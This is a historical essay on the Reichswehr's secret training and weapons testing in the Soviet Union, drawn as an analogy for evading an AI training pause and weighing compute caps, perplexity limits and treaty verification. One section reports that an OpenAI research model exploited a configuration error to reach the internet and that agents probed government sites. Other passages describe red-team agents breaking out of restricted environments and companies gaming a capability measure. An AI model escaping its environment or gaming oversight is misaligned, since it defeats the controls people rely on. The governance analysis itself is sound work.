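# Weimar Germany's Secret Rearmament in the Soviet Union and Its Lessons for an AI Training Pause

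## What the Versailles Treaty banned, and what an AI training pause would ban

Between 1922 and 1933, the German armed forces, known as the Reichswehr, secretly carried out military work in the Soviet Union that the Treaty of Versailles had banned after the First World War. They trained pilots and tested aircraft at Lipetsk, a town south of Moscow. They also ran a tank school, code-named Kama, near Kazan on the Volga, and tested chemical weapons at a site called Tomka, farther down the Volga. The Soviet government consented and shared in the results, while front companies and disguised budgets hid the funding. The arrangement ended in 1933, after Hitler came to power, without any Allied government forcing it to end.

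A party to a pause on training advanced AI might also secretly continue what it had promised to stop. Researchers have drafted a treaty for such a pause, and at the end of November 2026 the heads of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, asked rival companies to agree on shared limits. Germany's secret rearmament is a long and well-documented example of a state accepting a limit and then evading it abroad.

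### The limits on Germany

The treaty cut the German army to 100,000 men. Johnson's *The Road to Worldwide Conflagration* puts the wartime force at more than 5 million. The treaty also abolished conscription, so that Germany could not build up a reserve by passing large numbers of young men through the ranks. It banned military aircraft, tanks, submarines and poison gas. A body of Allied officers, the Inter-Allied Military Control Commission (the Control Commission), went to Germany to oversee the destruction of stockpiles and the conversion of arms factories to civilian production.

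Five victorious powers negotiated these terms: the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan. Germany had almost no say in them. Russia was in a civil war whose outcome was still unclear, and the conference invited no Russian delegates. Soviet Russia therefore never became a party to the treaty and had no duty under it to refuse when the Reichswehr later looked for a host. The US Senate rejected the treaty, which left fewer powers to enforce it. The victors had presented German disarmament as a first step that the other major powers would follow, but by 1923, in Johnson's account, the League of Nations' work on general disarmament had stalled.

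The main dates run as follows.

- June 1919: Germany signs the Treaty of Versailles.
- January 1920: the treaty takes effect.
- April 1922: Germany and Soviet Russia restore diplomatic relations in the Treaty of Rapallo.
- April 1925: German and Soviet officers agree on the flying school at Lipetsk.
- 1926: the two sides agree on the tank school at Kama, where courses begin in 1929.
- January 1927: the Allies withdraw the Control Commission from Germany.
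- 1928: gas trials begin at Tomka.
- 1933: Hitler becomes chancellor in January. By the autumn the Germans have left all three sites, and in October Germany walks out of the League of Nations.
- March 1935: Germany announces that it has an air force and brings back conscription, openly discarding the treaty's military limits.

Germany ran a forbidden program at Lipetsk for eight of those sixteen years, and for six of the eight, no Control Commission operated even inside Germany.

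### Training runs, compute and AI chips

A modern AI model is a program whose behavior depends on numbers called weights. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put the number of weights at hundreds of billions to trillions. Engineers set the weights through a computation called a training run, not by hand. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next piece of a text, and an automatic procedure compares the prediction with what actually came next and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next prediction. Repeating this over a vast body of text takes weeks or months. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as writing code or solving science problems, and the procedure strengthens the behavior that earned a good score.

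Compute is the amount of calculation that all this requires. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. AI chips are processors built to do huge numbers of these operations at once. If one chip sustains 10^15 operations a second, a realistic order of magnitude for current hardware, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would take it 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years. A thousand such chips, working together with no loss of efficiency, would finish in under twelve days. Developers of the most advanced models therefore need thousands of chips in one place or closely linked, and the buildings and electricity to run them.

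Proposals for a pause target large training runs mainly because the hardware they need is physically bulky. Progress in AI comes from more compute and better algorithms. An algorithm can be written in a notebook, but chips are expensive and specialized, and few companies can make them. Scher and colleagues argue that this makes a limit on training scale practical to verify, because a coalition of states could find existing chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor how their owners use them. People could also keep using current models under the limit, since running a finished model requires no new training run.

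A compute limit becomes less effective over time because better algorithms and data yield a more capable model from the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues concede this and therefore propose restrictions on research as well. The Versailles manpower ceiling of 100,000 men had less of this problem, though better training could make the same number of men more effective.

### A company's own pause

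OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in late September 2026, after one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company barred internet access and then had teams of AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training on 1 October.

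OpenAI also set its own condition for resuming training. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* quotes the company as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which left OpenAI to judge whether the condition had been met. This was the company's second pause in three months, and it expected to have to pause again.

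A company can start this kind of pause quickly because it needs nobody else's agreement. Without that agreement, though, the pause restrains nobody else and puts the company that stops at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI later said the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost".

### Limits agreed among companies

That drawback is part of the case for a shared limit. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Before passing each threshold, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards.

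They favor perplexity as the measure, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the week before. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. If the model gives probability p to the word that actually comes next, the loss for that word is −ln p, and perplexity is e raised to the average loss over a long text. A model that always gave the right word a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four words. A lower score means better prediction, so companies would agree not to train models that scored below a set limit. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's own figures showed competitors where the company stood, but judged the need for shared safety measures more urgent.

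Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the rival company Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Pretraining loss does not reflect the capabilities that reinforcement learning adds, and these can be large. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A cap on pretraining alone would give companies a reason to push harder on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and would leave them free to look for better training methods in the meantime.

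Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) share the second of these worries in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. Companies under a cap would keep discovering improvements they could not yet use, so a company that broke the limit, or saw it relaxed, could catch up very quickly. They also think further reinforcement learning on today's pretrained models could plausibly produce a superhuman AI researcher even under a cap. They still support the proposal, because they think a delay is worth having unless the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the extra time did good, and because companies could extend a partial standard later. This seems a fair reading of the proposal as a first step, but it depends on the companies taking the later steps.

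### A treaty between states

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, published its draft agreement in November 2025. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states and sit on the council that governs the agreement. The coalition would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need its approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

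The upper threshold is low enough that a company could not lawfully repeat the training runs of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Scher and colleagues estimate that the first took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and the second about 5 × 10^24. They chose a cautious threshold because nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous model. They want an agreement between states because, if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. They acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

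The draft differs from the companies' proposal in who signs and what it measures. It measures compute, an input that outsiders can estimate from chips and power use. The companies' proposal uses perplexity, a result that each company obtains on its own machines and that reflects improvements in algorithms that a compute limit misses. In its policy plans, OpenAI wants to build voluntary industry standards "with or without government support" and, separately, to advocate international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

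### Where the limit applies, who may look, and what follows a breach

The Versailles ban on making or importing tanks and poison gas applied in Germany. A separate article barred Germany from sending military missions to other countries, so the schools in the Soviet Union were still a breach, but the Control Commission had no authority there. OpenAI's September pause covered OpenAI's own training. A limit agreed among companies would presumably apply to its signatories wherever they trained, and would not apply to other companies. A treaty would apply to everyone on its members' territory, but not in states that declined to join. The MIRI draft provides for benefits or pressure to bring those states in.

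The companies have made offers on inspection but have not agreed on a common arrangement. Larsen and colleagues point out that Pachocki named no adjudicator for his limits. They think a perplexity cap would need technical auditors able to read a company's training algorithms and datasets, since a company could otherwise game the measure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organizations, with access comparable to that of the company's internal risk assessment teams. In a pilot review at OpenAI earlier in 2026, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several vulnerabilities in the company's internal system, Reuters reported. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The MIRI draft goes much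 further. It includes inspections on demand, protection for whistleblowers' reports as a source of evidence, and separate intelligence work by the United States and China, so that each can check compliance to its own satisfaction.

The consequences for breaking the rules are the least developed part of the company proposals. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. A company that ends its own pause early breaks no agreement. The MIRI draft provides for sanctions and visa bans and, if those fail, for disrupting a project to build superintelligence. The Versailles Treaty was also backed by force. Allied troops occupied the Rhineland until 1930, including during the first five years of the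 school at Lipetsk.

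## Why the Soviet Union agreed to host forbidden German military work

Foreign hosting means going to another state, with its consent, to do something forbidden at home. The flying school at Lipetsk is an example, because the Soviet air force handed over the airfield knowing what the Germans wanted it for.

Hosting differs from arms exports because the guest country moves the forbidden work itself abroad and later brings home the trained men and the designs, whereas an exporter ships finished weapons that strengthen the buyer's army. Hosting also differs from an open alliance. Germany and the Soviet Union made no public promise to support each other in war, and when the Soviets raised the idea of attacking Poland together, the Germans put them off. Goldberg (1966), in a thesis on relations between the two countries up to 1926, called the relationship "collaboration not alliance".

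A company can also do forbidden work in a neutral country. Hale (1989), in *German-Soviet Military Relations in the Era of Rapallo*, mentions aircraft that Fokker built in the Netherlands. A neutral government may know little about such a firm and can close it under its own laws without breaking a promise. But a government that has agreed to host the work and shares in the results has its own reasons to keep it secret.

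### A common enemy

One of the first channels between the German army and the Soviet leadership was Karl Radek, a senior Bolshevik who had entered Germany illegally to help Communists overthrow the government. The authorities arrested him in January 1919 and later moved him from a Berlin prison to house arrest in the home of a senior staff officer. There, according to Johnson, he met General Hans von Seeckt, who would command the Reichswehr from 1920 to 1926.

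The two men agreed to send an unofficial envoy to Moscow. They chose Enver Pasha, the former Ottoman war minister, who was hiding in Germany because of his part in atrocities against Armenians. His first flight east, in 1919, ended with a crash landing in Lithuania, where the new government caught him carrying German military papers and detained him. A German officer got him out. In August 1920 he reached Moscow and wrote to Seeckt that a powerful faction there, including Leon Trotsky, the head of the Red Army, wanted an understanding with Germany. The faction would accept the German frontier of 1914, which meant there would be no Polish state. Enver also asked whether Seeckt could supply smuggled arms and reports on the Polish army. Nobody knows how Seeckt replied.

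Poland, re-established after the war, held land that had belonged to Germany and to the Russian Empire, and it was France's main ally in the east. In Hale's reconstruction, Seeckt reasoned that if Poland fell, France's eastern alliances would collapse, followed by the postwar settlement that France upheld. A disarmed Germany could not bring this about alone, and Soviet Russia was the only large neighbor that wanted the same thing.

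In the summer of 1920 the Red Army was advancing on Warsaw. The German cabinet declared neutrality in July, but Seeckt secretly wrote to his senior officers that "Poland must and will be wiped off the map", and the Reichswehr passed intelligence to the Red Army and helped sell it equipment. The Poles then drove the Red Army back. That year the Allies also refused Seeckt's request to raise the German army's limit of 100,000 men. Hale sees the autumn of 1920 as a turning point, when the two armies gave up hope of destroying Poland with the forces they already had. They now knew that each would have to rebuild first, and that Germany would have to do much of its rebuilding abroad.

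Hostility to Poland led the two sides to talk, but the Soviet Union let a foreign army train on its soil because it had few alternatives. Civil war had wrecked its arms industry, and Goldberg points out that it could expect no help from France, Britain or the United States. Trotsky wanted German capital and engineers for the factories, and German instruction for his officers. The Reichswehr had only recently crushed Communist risings in German cities, but Lenin had argued that a Communist state should exploit the quarrels among capitalist ones, which justified working with it. Each side was strengthening a partner whose political system it hoped would fall. Seeckt proposed in 1922 to expand trade with Russia in order to "undermine the very idea of the Soviet system".

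### Special Group Russia

Seeckt set up a secret office, Sondergruppe Russland (Special Group Russia), to manage the work. Hale dates it to November 1920 and Johnson to 1921. It sat inside the Truppenamt, the office that had quietly replaced the banned General Staff. The group's early task was to find German arms firms willing to work in Soviet Russia and help them through the negotiations.

In January 1921 the group sent a former head of German intelligence to Moscow to make preparations. In April the Soviet representative in Berlin, Vigdor Kopp, reported to Trotsky that three firms were ready: Albatros to build aircraft, Blohm & Voss to build submarines, and Krupp to make shells and munitions. A technical mission then inspected the Soviet factories the firms were supposed to use and found them in total disrepair. One of its members advised the Reichswehr to give up on existing plants altogether.

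New plants needed capital, and the firms would not risk their own. Two decisions in 1921 got around this. Lenin approved a system of concessions, under which a foreign company leased and ran a Soviet factory, mine or farm and shared the profit with the state. That autumn the German chancellor, Joseph Wirth, reportedly made 75 million marks available to Seeckt so that the Reichswehr could guarantee firms against losses. From March 1922 the Reichswehr invested directly in Soviet plants, including an aircraft works at Fili, outside Moscow, and a poison gas complex near Samara.

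### Did the Treaty of Rapallo have a military side?

All of this was under way before Germany and Soviet Russia restored full diplomatic relations in April 1922. They did so during an international conference at Genoa on the economic reconstruction of Europe. On Easter Sunday the German delegates went to the Soviet delegation's hotel and signed a separate treaty, named after the neighboring town of Rapallo.

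The two sides dropped their war claims against each other and promised each other their most favorable trading terms. In Article 5, which German History in Documents and Images reproduces, the German government also promised "all possible support" for agreements that private firms were proposing. The two sides exchanged ambassadors, and the German government could now provide capital openly.

Rumors that the Treaty of Rapallo had a secret military annex began almost at once. At the end of April a Riga newspaper printed a supposed text that obliged Germany to arm 180 Soviet infantry divisions, and the London *Times* reprinted it. The German and Soviet governments both denied the story. Historians found nothing to support it in the German documents that became available after the Second World War, and most concluded that the German army had played no part in the treaty. The story survives in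 popular history. HistoryNet describes "secret provisions" that covered weapons factories and schools for tank and gas warfare, although those schools came out of separate agreements between the two armies several years later. Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Treaty of Rapallo* more accurately describes the treaty as opening the way to military cooperation without mentioning it in the public text.

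Hale accepts that the Rapallo treaty had no secret clause, but she thinks historians were wrong to infer that the army had nothing to do with it. Before the Genoa conference, the Western powers had planned a consortium to invest jointly in Soviet Russia. This would have filled the country with Western business people, who would eventually have come across the Reichswehr's projects. A separate German treaty kept Germany out of the consortium and gave German firms official backing. Two leading German delegates, Wirth and the diplomat Ago von Maltzan, knew about Seeckt's plans. Seeckt's close aide Otto Hasse was also at Genoa, and the day after the signing he wrote to Maltzan about the treaty's value and the Junkers company's concession in Russia.

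The usual explanation rests largely on Maltzan's own account. He said the German delegates heard that the Soviets and the Western powers were about to reach an agreement without them that might expose Germany to Soviet reparations claims, and they signed to avoid being isolated. Hale replies that Maltzan had every reason to tell the Allies this. She also admits that her own view has trouble explaining why the Germans chose to wait when they could have signed a similar treaty in Berlin two weeks earlier.

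She acknowledges that her evidence is circumstantial, and participants destroyed many of the relevant papers. It shows that the army had a motive and that sympathizers were present. Hasse's letter shows that the army welcomed the treaty, not that it brought the treaty about. For the history of hosting, the order of events matters more than who inspired the treaty. Special Group Russia, the concessions and the first subsidies all came before Rapallo, so the treaty made an existing arrangement safer and cheaper.

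### What each side gave and got

The two armies now began to deal with each other directly, and in August 1923 they signed an agreement that became the basis for joint training. In 1924 Seeckt sent a small team of former air force officers to help reorganize Soviet flying schools and advise aircraft designers. That year the Soviets also offered the Germans the use of Lipetsk.

Germany mainly got space and secrecy. Seeckt wanted banned production to continue where the Control Commission could not reach it, to keep specialists employed and factories available for a future war with France. Later he wanted a place to train officers on new weapons, test prototypes and work out how to use them.

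The Soviet Union got capital, technology and training. Johnson counts 255 concession or technical-aid agreements that the Red Army's negotiators worked on with German firms over twelve years. Because this is a count of negotiations, it is a poor guide to how many plants ever ran. The agreements covered modernizing factories, producing weapons and even managing large farms. From 1924 onward, 156 senior Soviet officers traveled to Germany to attend maneuvers and training courses. These visits began while the Control Commission was still in the country.

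Soviet tank production rose from 26 in 1928 to 3,121 in 1932. Johnson attributes this partly to German help, though Soviet military spending was also rising very fast. The German role in chemical weapons is clearer. German scientists and engineers were managing about half of the Soviet chemical weapons production program by 1931, according to Johnson's article *Sowing the Wind* in War on the Rocks.

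The Soviet gains were harder to reverse than the German ones. A factory that German engineers had equipped would stay in the Soviet Union even if the partnership ended. The Germans could count on keeping only what they could carry home, mostly trained people and designs.

### From factories to leased bases

The first plan, to move German arms production to Soviet territory, largely failed. War on the Rocks attributes this to the economic conditions of early Soviet Russia. The most important venture, the Junkers works at Fili, became one of the most productive aircraft plants in the country, but it still disappointed both governments and lost its owner a great deal of money.

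A training base was easier for the Soviet Union to host than a factory. A factory needs customers and a steady supply of materials and skilled workers, which a country just out of civil war and famine could not reliably provide. A base needs land, privacy and a limited number of people, and the guest can bring in most of the equipment. A base also met the Reichswehr's greatest need by the mid-1920s. An army of 100,000 men had little immediate use for mass production, but without aircraft or tanks to practice with, its officers would forget, or never learn, how to fight with them.

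The Reichswehr therefore began to lease sites from the Soviets, starting with Lipetsk. A contract for joint research on poison gas followed in August 1926. As part of the rent for Lipetsk, the Germans had to train Soviet officers and mechanics there and give the Soviet air force access to all the technology they brought.

The change was gradual. The first lease came more than a year before the press exposed the factory program in December 1926, and German firms kept supplying machine tools and engineers to Soviet industry until 1933. After the exposure, the bases became the center of the Reichswehr's own work in the Soviet Union, and Lipetsk grew quickly.

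### How much the German government knew

The evidence suggests that the evasion began as something between a Reichswehr operation hidden from the government and a German state policy that ministers knew about and approved, and that it later became state policy.

A few civilians knew about the work from early on. In January 1921 Seeckt discussed the plans with Maltzan and with Wirth, then finance minister, and the three decided not to tell President Friedrich Ebert. Several senior finance officials and two members of the parliamentary appropriations committee learned about the secret funding. Hale could find only a handful of such names. Even within the army, only a very limited circle of officers knew, according to the editor's introduction to Speidel (1953), *Reichswehr und Rote Armee*, a memoir by an officer who took part from 1927.

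Johnson's wording varies on how much the government as a whole knew. *Sowing the Wind* calls it "largely ignorant" of the army's activities in 1926 and mentions "black funds" that the Reichswehr hid from it. *How an International Order Died* (Johnson 2021) describes the civilian government as "only partially aware". The second description fits Hale's evidence better, since one chancellor had helped to pay for the work. Both fit a cabinet in which one or two ministers knew a good deal and the rest knew very little. The ministers who knew little could deny the work to foreign diplomats in good faith.

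That position became much harder to hold after December 1926, when the scandal brought down the government. After what Johnson calls a "political pause" and further revelations in early 1928, the cooperation resumed and expanded with the approval of the foreign minister, Gustav Stresemann. Stresemann, who had won the Nobel Peace Prize for reconciliation with France, privately encouraged illegal rearmament. From then on, the program is difficult to describe as the work of a disobedient army.

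### The costs of depending on a host

The pause also showed that the arrangement was vulnerable to politics in both capitals, because Stalin had to approve its resumption as well. Either side could have badly embarrassed the other by exposing the work. The Germans feared that the Allies would use proof of the violations as an excuse to occupy the whole country. The Soviet leaders feared losing their standing as leaders of world revolution if workers abroad learned that the Soviets were training beside aristocratic officers who had shot revolutionaries. These risks gave both governments a reason to keep quiet even when they distrusted each other.

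The Soviets took more than the Germans meant to give. They copied German designs, which the agreements largely allowed, and stole blueprints when they were dissatisfied with what they received. A Red Army report on the tank school listed features that Soviet designers had adopted from German tanks, including Krupp's suspension for the T-28. The Germans had few ways to object, since they could hardly complain to a court or another government. They also took the idea of a three-man turret from the T-28.

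Goldberg concluded that the partnership lasted only as long as it suited both sides, and that conclusion holds up well. He also thought that the partnership declined from 1924, when Germany's economy recovered and other countries began to recognize the Soviet government, and that the military work was too slight to affect the balance of power. Neither claim fits what Johnson later found in Russian and German archives, which show that the military work grew after 1926 and peaked in 1931. Both countries were less isolated by then, but the Versailles bans remained in force, so the Reichswehr still needed somewhere to use tanks and military aircraft.

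Hitler hated communism, but he did not close the German bases in the Soviet Union when he took office. Most ran for one more season and shut once he felt confident enough to train and test inside Germany. The Soviets had not asked for the closures. Between 1934 and 1938 their envoys repeatedly offered to renew the military partnership, but Hitler's government accepted such an offer only in 1939, when he wanted Soviet cooperation for his attack on Poland.

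## What the Germans did at Lipetsk, Kama and Tomka

The Reichswehr went to the Soviet Union for work it could not disguise in Germany. A future fighter pilot could train at a civilian flying school at home, and engineers could test aerial cameras in Germany because survey companies used the same equipment. Air combat practice, bombing runs and tank gunnery had no civilian explanation. Speidel describes Lipetsk as the last stage of a course that began in Germany, and as the place where the army tested aircraft with their guns and bombs.

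The defense ministry in Berlin ran Lipetsk through a disguised air inspectorate, Kama through its motor transport inspectorate, and Tomka through its artillery inspectorate. An office in Moscow, Zentrale Moskau, handled supplies, travel and dealings with the Soviet authorities for all three sites.

Much of what follows comes from Speidel, who planned air work in Berlin and flew in the Soviet Union. He wrote from memory some twenty years later, and he says his account is well founded only for the air force. Historians who have used the archives are more reliable on the tank school and the gas sites.

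### The airfield at Lipetsk

The Soviets first offered an airfield at Odessa, on the Black Sea, which would have suited both land and naval aircraft. After the German navy dropped out, the army needed only a land base and accepted Lipetsk, a spa town of about 25,000 people some 400 kilometers from Moscow. The airfield was large but primitive. The Germans began rebuilding it in 1924, and the two sides signed their agreement on 15 April 1925.

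According to Junge's *Lipetsk, the hidden German flying school*, a history written for a website about Fokker aircraft, the terms let the Germans train at Lipetsk, fly wherever they liked, and test weapons and prototypes. In return, the school had to pay its rent in training and technology, keep in direct contact with Soviet air force institutions, and let Soviet pilots fly the German prototypes.

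The first aircraft at Lipetsk came from an order the Reichswehr placed in 1923, while French and Belgian troops were occupying the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region. It ordered 100 fighters from Fokker's Dutch factory, but the confrontation ended before they arrived. According to Junge, the Germans sold the 50 older D.XIs to Romania and sent the 50 new D.XIIIs to Lipetsk. Speidel remembers about 100 fighters being bought for the school, a figure that probably reflects the original order.

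The D.XIII had a 570-horsepower British Napier Lion engine and was the fastest fighter in Europe in 1923, but a few years later it was out of date. Berlin sent no replacements, so the mechanics assembled working aircraft from the parts of broken ones. By Junge's count, the base had about 60 aircraft in 1929, including 43 D.XIIIs. Most of the others were two-seaters from the German firms Heinkel and Albatros.

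The aging Fokkers climbed poorly and carried no oxygen, so students got little practice at high altitude. The instructors turned to low-level attacks instead, and by the end of the 1920s they had fitted some fighters with bomb racks. Speidel regards these as the first fighter-bombers. He admits that the students' aircraft fell further short of what a modern air force would need every year.

The base grew quickly. At its full size in 1928 it had five large hangars, a workshop, two engine test bays, housing for staff and students, a clinic, a library and a bunker-like building for testing weapons. Walter Stahr, a retired major who had commanded fighters in the First World War, ran it for its first five years. A Soviet liaison officer worked beside him, and Speidel says the Germans soon could not have managed without the officer's help in getting food and other daily supplies.

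### A year at Lipetsk

According to Speidel, about 60 Germans lived at the base all year, many of them civilian instructors and mechanics. In summer, around 50 course members and between 70 and 100 test staff joined them, bringing the usual total to about 200. That total rose to about 300 after 1930, when testing became the main work. Another estimate is lower than Speidel's, at 140 Germans in an average summer and 40 in winter.

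The instructors spent the winter working out how fighters should attack and defend themselves, flying with skis on the aircraft when there was snow. They needed new tactics because their own combat experience dated from 1918 and other air forces had since changed theirs. In summer they taught these tactics to students, who flew first alone, then in small groups and finally in squadrons of nine. Two squadrons could practice against each other.

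The students became younger over time. From 1925 to 1927 the school mainly gave refresher courses to fighter pilots from the First World War. Serving officers began learning to fly fighters in 1926. From 1928 the school concentrated on officer candidates who had just left school and had not yet joined the army. Younger pilots coped better with the physical strain, and the army could expect more years of service from them.

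Between 1928 and 1930 Lipetsk also trained observers, the second crewmen in reconnaissance aircraft, who navigated, took photographs, worked the radio and directed artillery fire. Their course lasted a year, half spent on theory and radio practice in Berlin and half on flying at Lipetsk. It ended at a Soviet army training ground near Voronezh, where the Germans flew from rough fields and corrected the aim of Soviet guns by radio.

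In these exercises, the Soviet batteries sometimes failed to respond when German aircraft arrived over the target at the agreed time. The Soviets always apologized politely, and Speidel could never prove that the failures were deliberate. When the Germans moved observer training to Braunschweig, in Germany, the Soviets were alarmed, apparently because they feared that the whole base would follow. The next year they asked the Germans to bring the course back and to train night bomber formations as well. The Reichswehr, which had no such bombers, refused but promised to expand testing at Lipetsk.

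The test group consisted of officers from the army's weapons office and specialists from its testing station and private firms. New aircraft first flew in Germany without weapons. The group then fitted them with guns, bombs and bombsights at Lipetsk and tested these in the air. The aim was to have designs ready for mass production without starting it, since a stock of finished aircraft would soon have been obsolete.

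In War on the Rocks, Johnson writes that all seven German aircraft makers sent prototypes to Lipetsk, but in his later paper he writes that the Germans signed contracts with six of the seven for prototypes to test there. Both could be true if one firm sent an aircraft without a contract, but "at least six" is the safer figure.

Each test season ended with a demonstration for a Soviet commission. In 1931 the Germans showed all their newest aircraft, and Soviet pilots flew them with great skill. Speidel insists that the Germans held nothing back and received very little in return. Junge disagrees on the first point, saying that the Germans never brought some equipment to Lipetsk, such as a device for sending photographs by radio from an aircraft to the ground. Speidel may well have resented how little the Soviets showed him, and so remembered his own side as more generous than it was.

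Junge and Speidel also differ on whether the two air forces flew together in training. Junge describes mock combat between nine German and nine Soviet aircraft, which led to regular competitions. Speidel says the Soviets promised a comparison of fighter units, then postponed it and finally cancelled it. According to him, the two sides worked together in the air only once, on a limited scale. Speidel's account is more believable because he took part in the program and because it is consistent with the two German squadrons practicing against each other.

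Contact on the ground was much closer. Soviet soldiers took technical courses from German foremen and then serviced the German aircraft. In the staff group alone, Junge counts 267 Soviet employees and 35 Germans. The Soviet air force therefore had its own people in the hangars day and night, and Speidel thought the Soviets could have shut the base down at any time.

In the autumn of 1933 Berlin sent Speidel to close Lipetsk, with full authority but no instructions. He found the atmosphere tense, and an unknown gunman had shot at the German commander one night. Talks stalled over the newest test aircraft, which both sides wanted, until Speidel went to Moscow and settled the matter with a Soviet air force general. The Germans took home everything they could move, including those aircraft, and left the Soviets the buildings and about 50 worn-out Fokkers.

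Junge dates the handover to 18 August and the final break to 15 September. *Albatros- und Heinkel-Flugzeuge bei der Fliegerschule der Reichswehr in Lipezk* (Korrell, 2007) dates the Reichswehr's departure to 12 October. The October date fits better with a negotiator who set out in the autumn and then bargained for weeks.

### How the Germans hid Lipetsk

On paper, the German base was the fourth squadron of a Soviet air unit. A few old Soviet reconnaissance aircraft stood on the field to support this cover story. Korrell identifies them as R-1s, a Soviet version of a British design, and reports that the Soviet unit moved to the Far East in the summer of 1929. After that, the old aircraft may have been almost the only support for the story. In Germany, the base went by the name of a scientific institute for testing aircraft.

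Soviet militia guarded the perimeter, but the Germans could come and go as they pleased. They could fly almost anywhere, apart from small closed areas over industrial plants. They wore civilian clothes or Soviet uniforms without badges of rank. The liaison officer checked all their contact with the outside world except their own courier service to Moscow. Their mail to Germany traveled in the embassy's diplomatic bag.

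Before an officer went to the Soviet Union for a long stay, the Reichswehr discharged him, with his consent, and removed his name from the official list of officers. He could not tell even his closest relatives where he was going. The army promised to take him back, but he had no legal claim to his post and could expect no help if the secret came out while he was away.

The men traveled in small groups on the express train to Riga. They carried genuine passports and transit visas with false names and occupations. The organizers chose each man's clothes, because soldiers buying their own civilian suits for the trip might all have looked alike. At Daugavpils, in Latvia, staff of the Soviet travel agency Intourist quietly took charge of them. Soviet border officials knew they were coming and politely waved them through, as they did for few genuine travelers. Some returned by ship and came ashore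 at night over the banks of the Kiel Canal to avoid German customs.

Freight was harder to hide than people. The Soviets supplied stone and timber, but the Germans imported all other building materials, even nails. They would not send anything through Poland. The remaining railway line crossed Lithuania and Latvia and involved six border and customs checks, so they used it only for goods that could pass as ordinary trade. Most of the rest went by sea from the free port of Stettin to Leningrad when the Gulf of Finland was clear of ice. Lipetsk had its own customs office, which could clear parts there instead of at the usual points of entry.

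On 28 May 1925 a freighter left Stettin with the 50 D.XIIIs in crates. According to Junge, each aircraft probably filled either one crate almost 12 meters long or two smaller ones. Later, test aircraft, some disguised as mail planes, flew to Lipetsk at great height without landing in the Baltic states.

Because the Germans could not load bombs and ammunition at Stettin, officers sailed them across the Baltic in small boats, some of which were lost with everything on board. Speidel describes how the bodies of pilots killed at Lipetsk came home in coffins packed inside crates labeled as machine parts. Customs officers who knew the secret helped smuggle them out of the port. The Reichswehr even sent British-made aircraft engines from the Soviet Union to the manufacturer in England for repair, and collected them without anyone discovering where they had been.

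### How many pilots trained at Lipetsk

Lipetsk could not have trained the 1,200 German pilots that some popular accounts claim. The courses each summer had room for only about 50 people, some of whom were observers. Even if every place had gone to a new pilot, nine seasons would have produced about 450. The 1,200 figure may be 120 with an extra zero, though that is a guess.

Speidel counts about 120 fighter pilots, or 13 a year, which is close to the target of ten a year in Junge's history. Speidel's 100 observers in three seasons also fit the 30 places Junge gives for the 1928 observer course. The totals in the two accounts agree exactly, but Junge lists Speidel as a source, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

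The larger figures cover other groups of people. In War on the Rocks, Johnson says nearly 1,000 Germans lived at Lipetsk, including mechanics and engineers as well as pilots and observers. An article on the history website Brewminate puts the total number of Germans trained across all the Soviet sites at fewer than 1,000. Both can be right, since many of the people who lived at Lipetsk went there to teach or test equipment.

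| Group | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fighter pilots trained at Lipetsk | about 120 | Speidel |
| Observers trained at Lipetsk | about 100 | Speidel |
| Ground crew trained at Lipetsk | 220 | Junge |
| Germans of all trades who lived at Lipetsk | nearly 1,000 | War on the Rocks |
| Germans trained at all the sites | fewer than 1,000 | Brewminate |

Speidel also mentions that Germany had 450 trained fliers available in 1933. That total includes men who had trained in Germany, so it is not the number trained at Lipetsk.

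### The tank school at Kama

The tank school lay near Kazan, about 800 kilometers east of Moscow. Its code name, Kama, combined the first two letters of Kazan and Malbrandt, the lieutenant colonel who chose the site.

The best evidence is that the school at Kama opened in 1929, the date Junge gives. Johnson's account implies 1927, and Speidel remembered a date around 1930. The two armies had agreed on the school in 1926, which left time for building, and a memoir by Klaus Müller that Johnson cites describes life at Kama from 1929 to 1933. A claim that at least 146 officers finished their training there between 1926 and 1929 therefore cannot be right.

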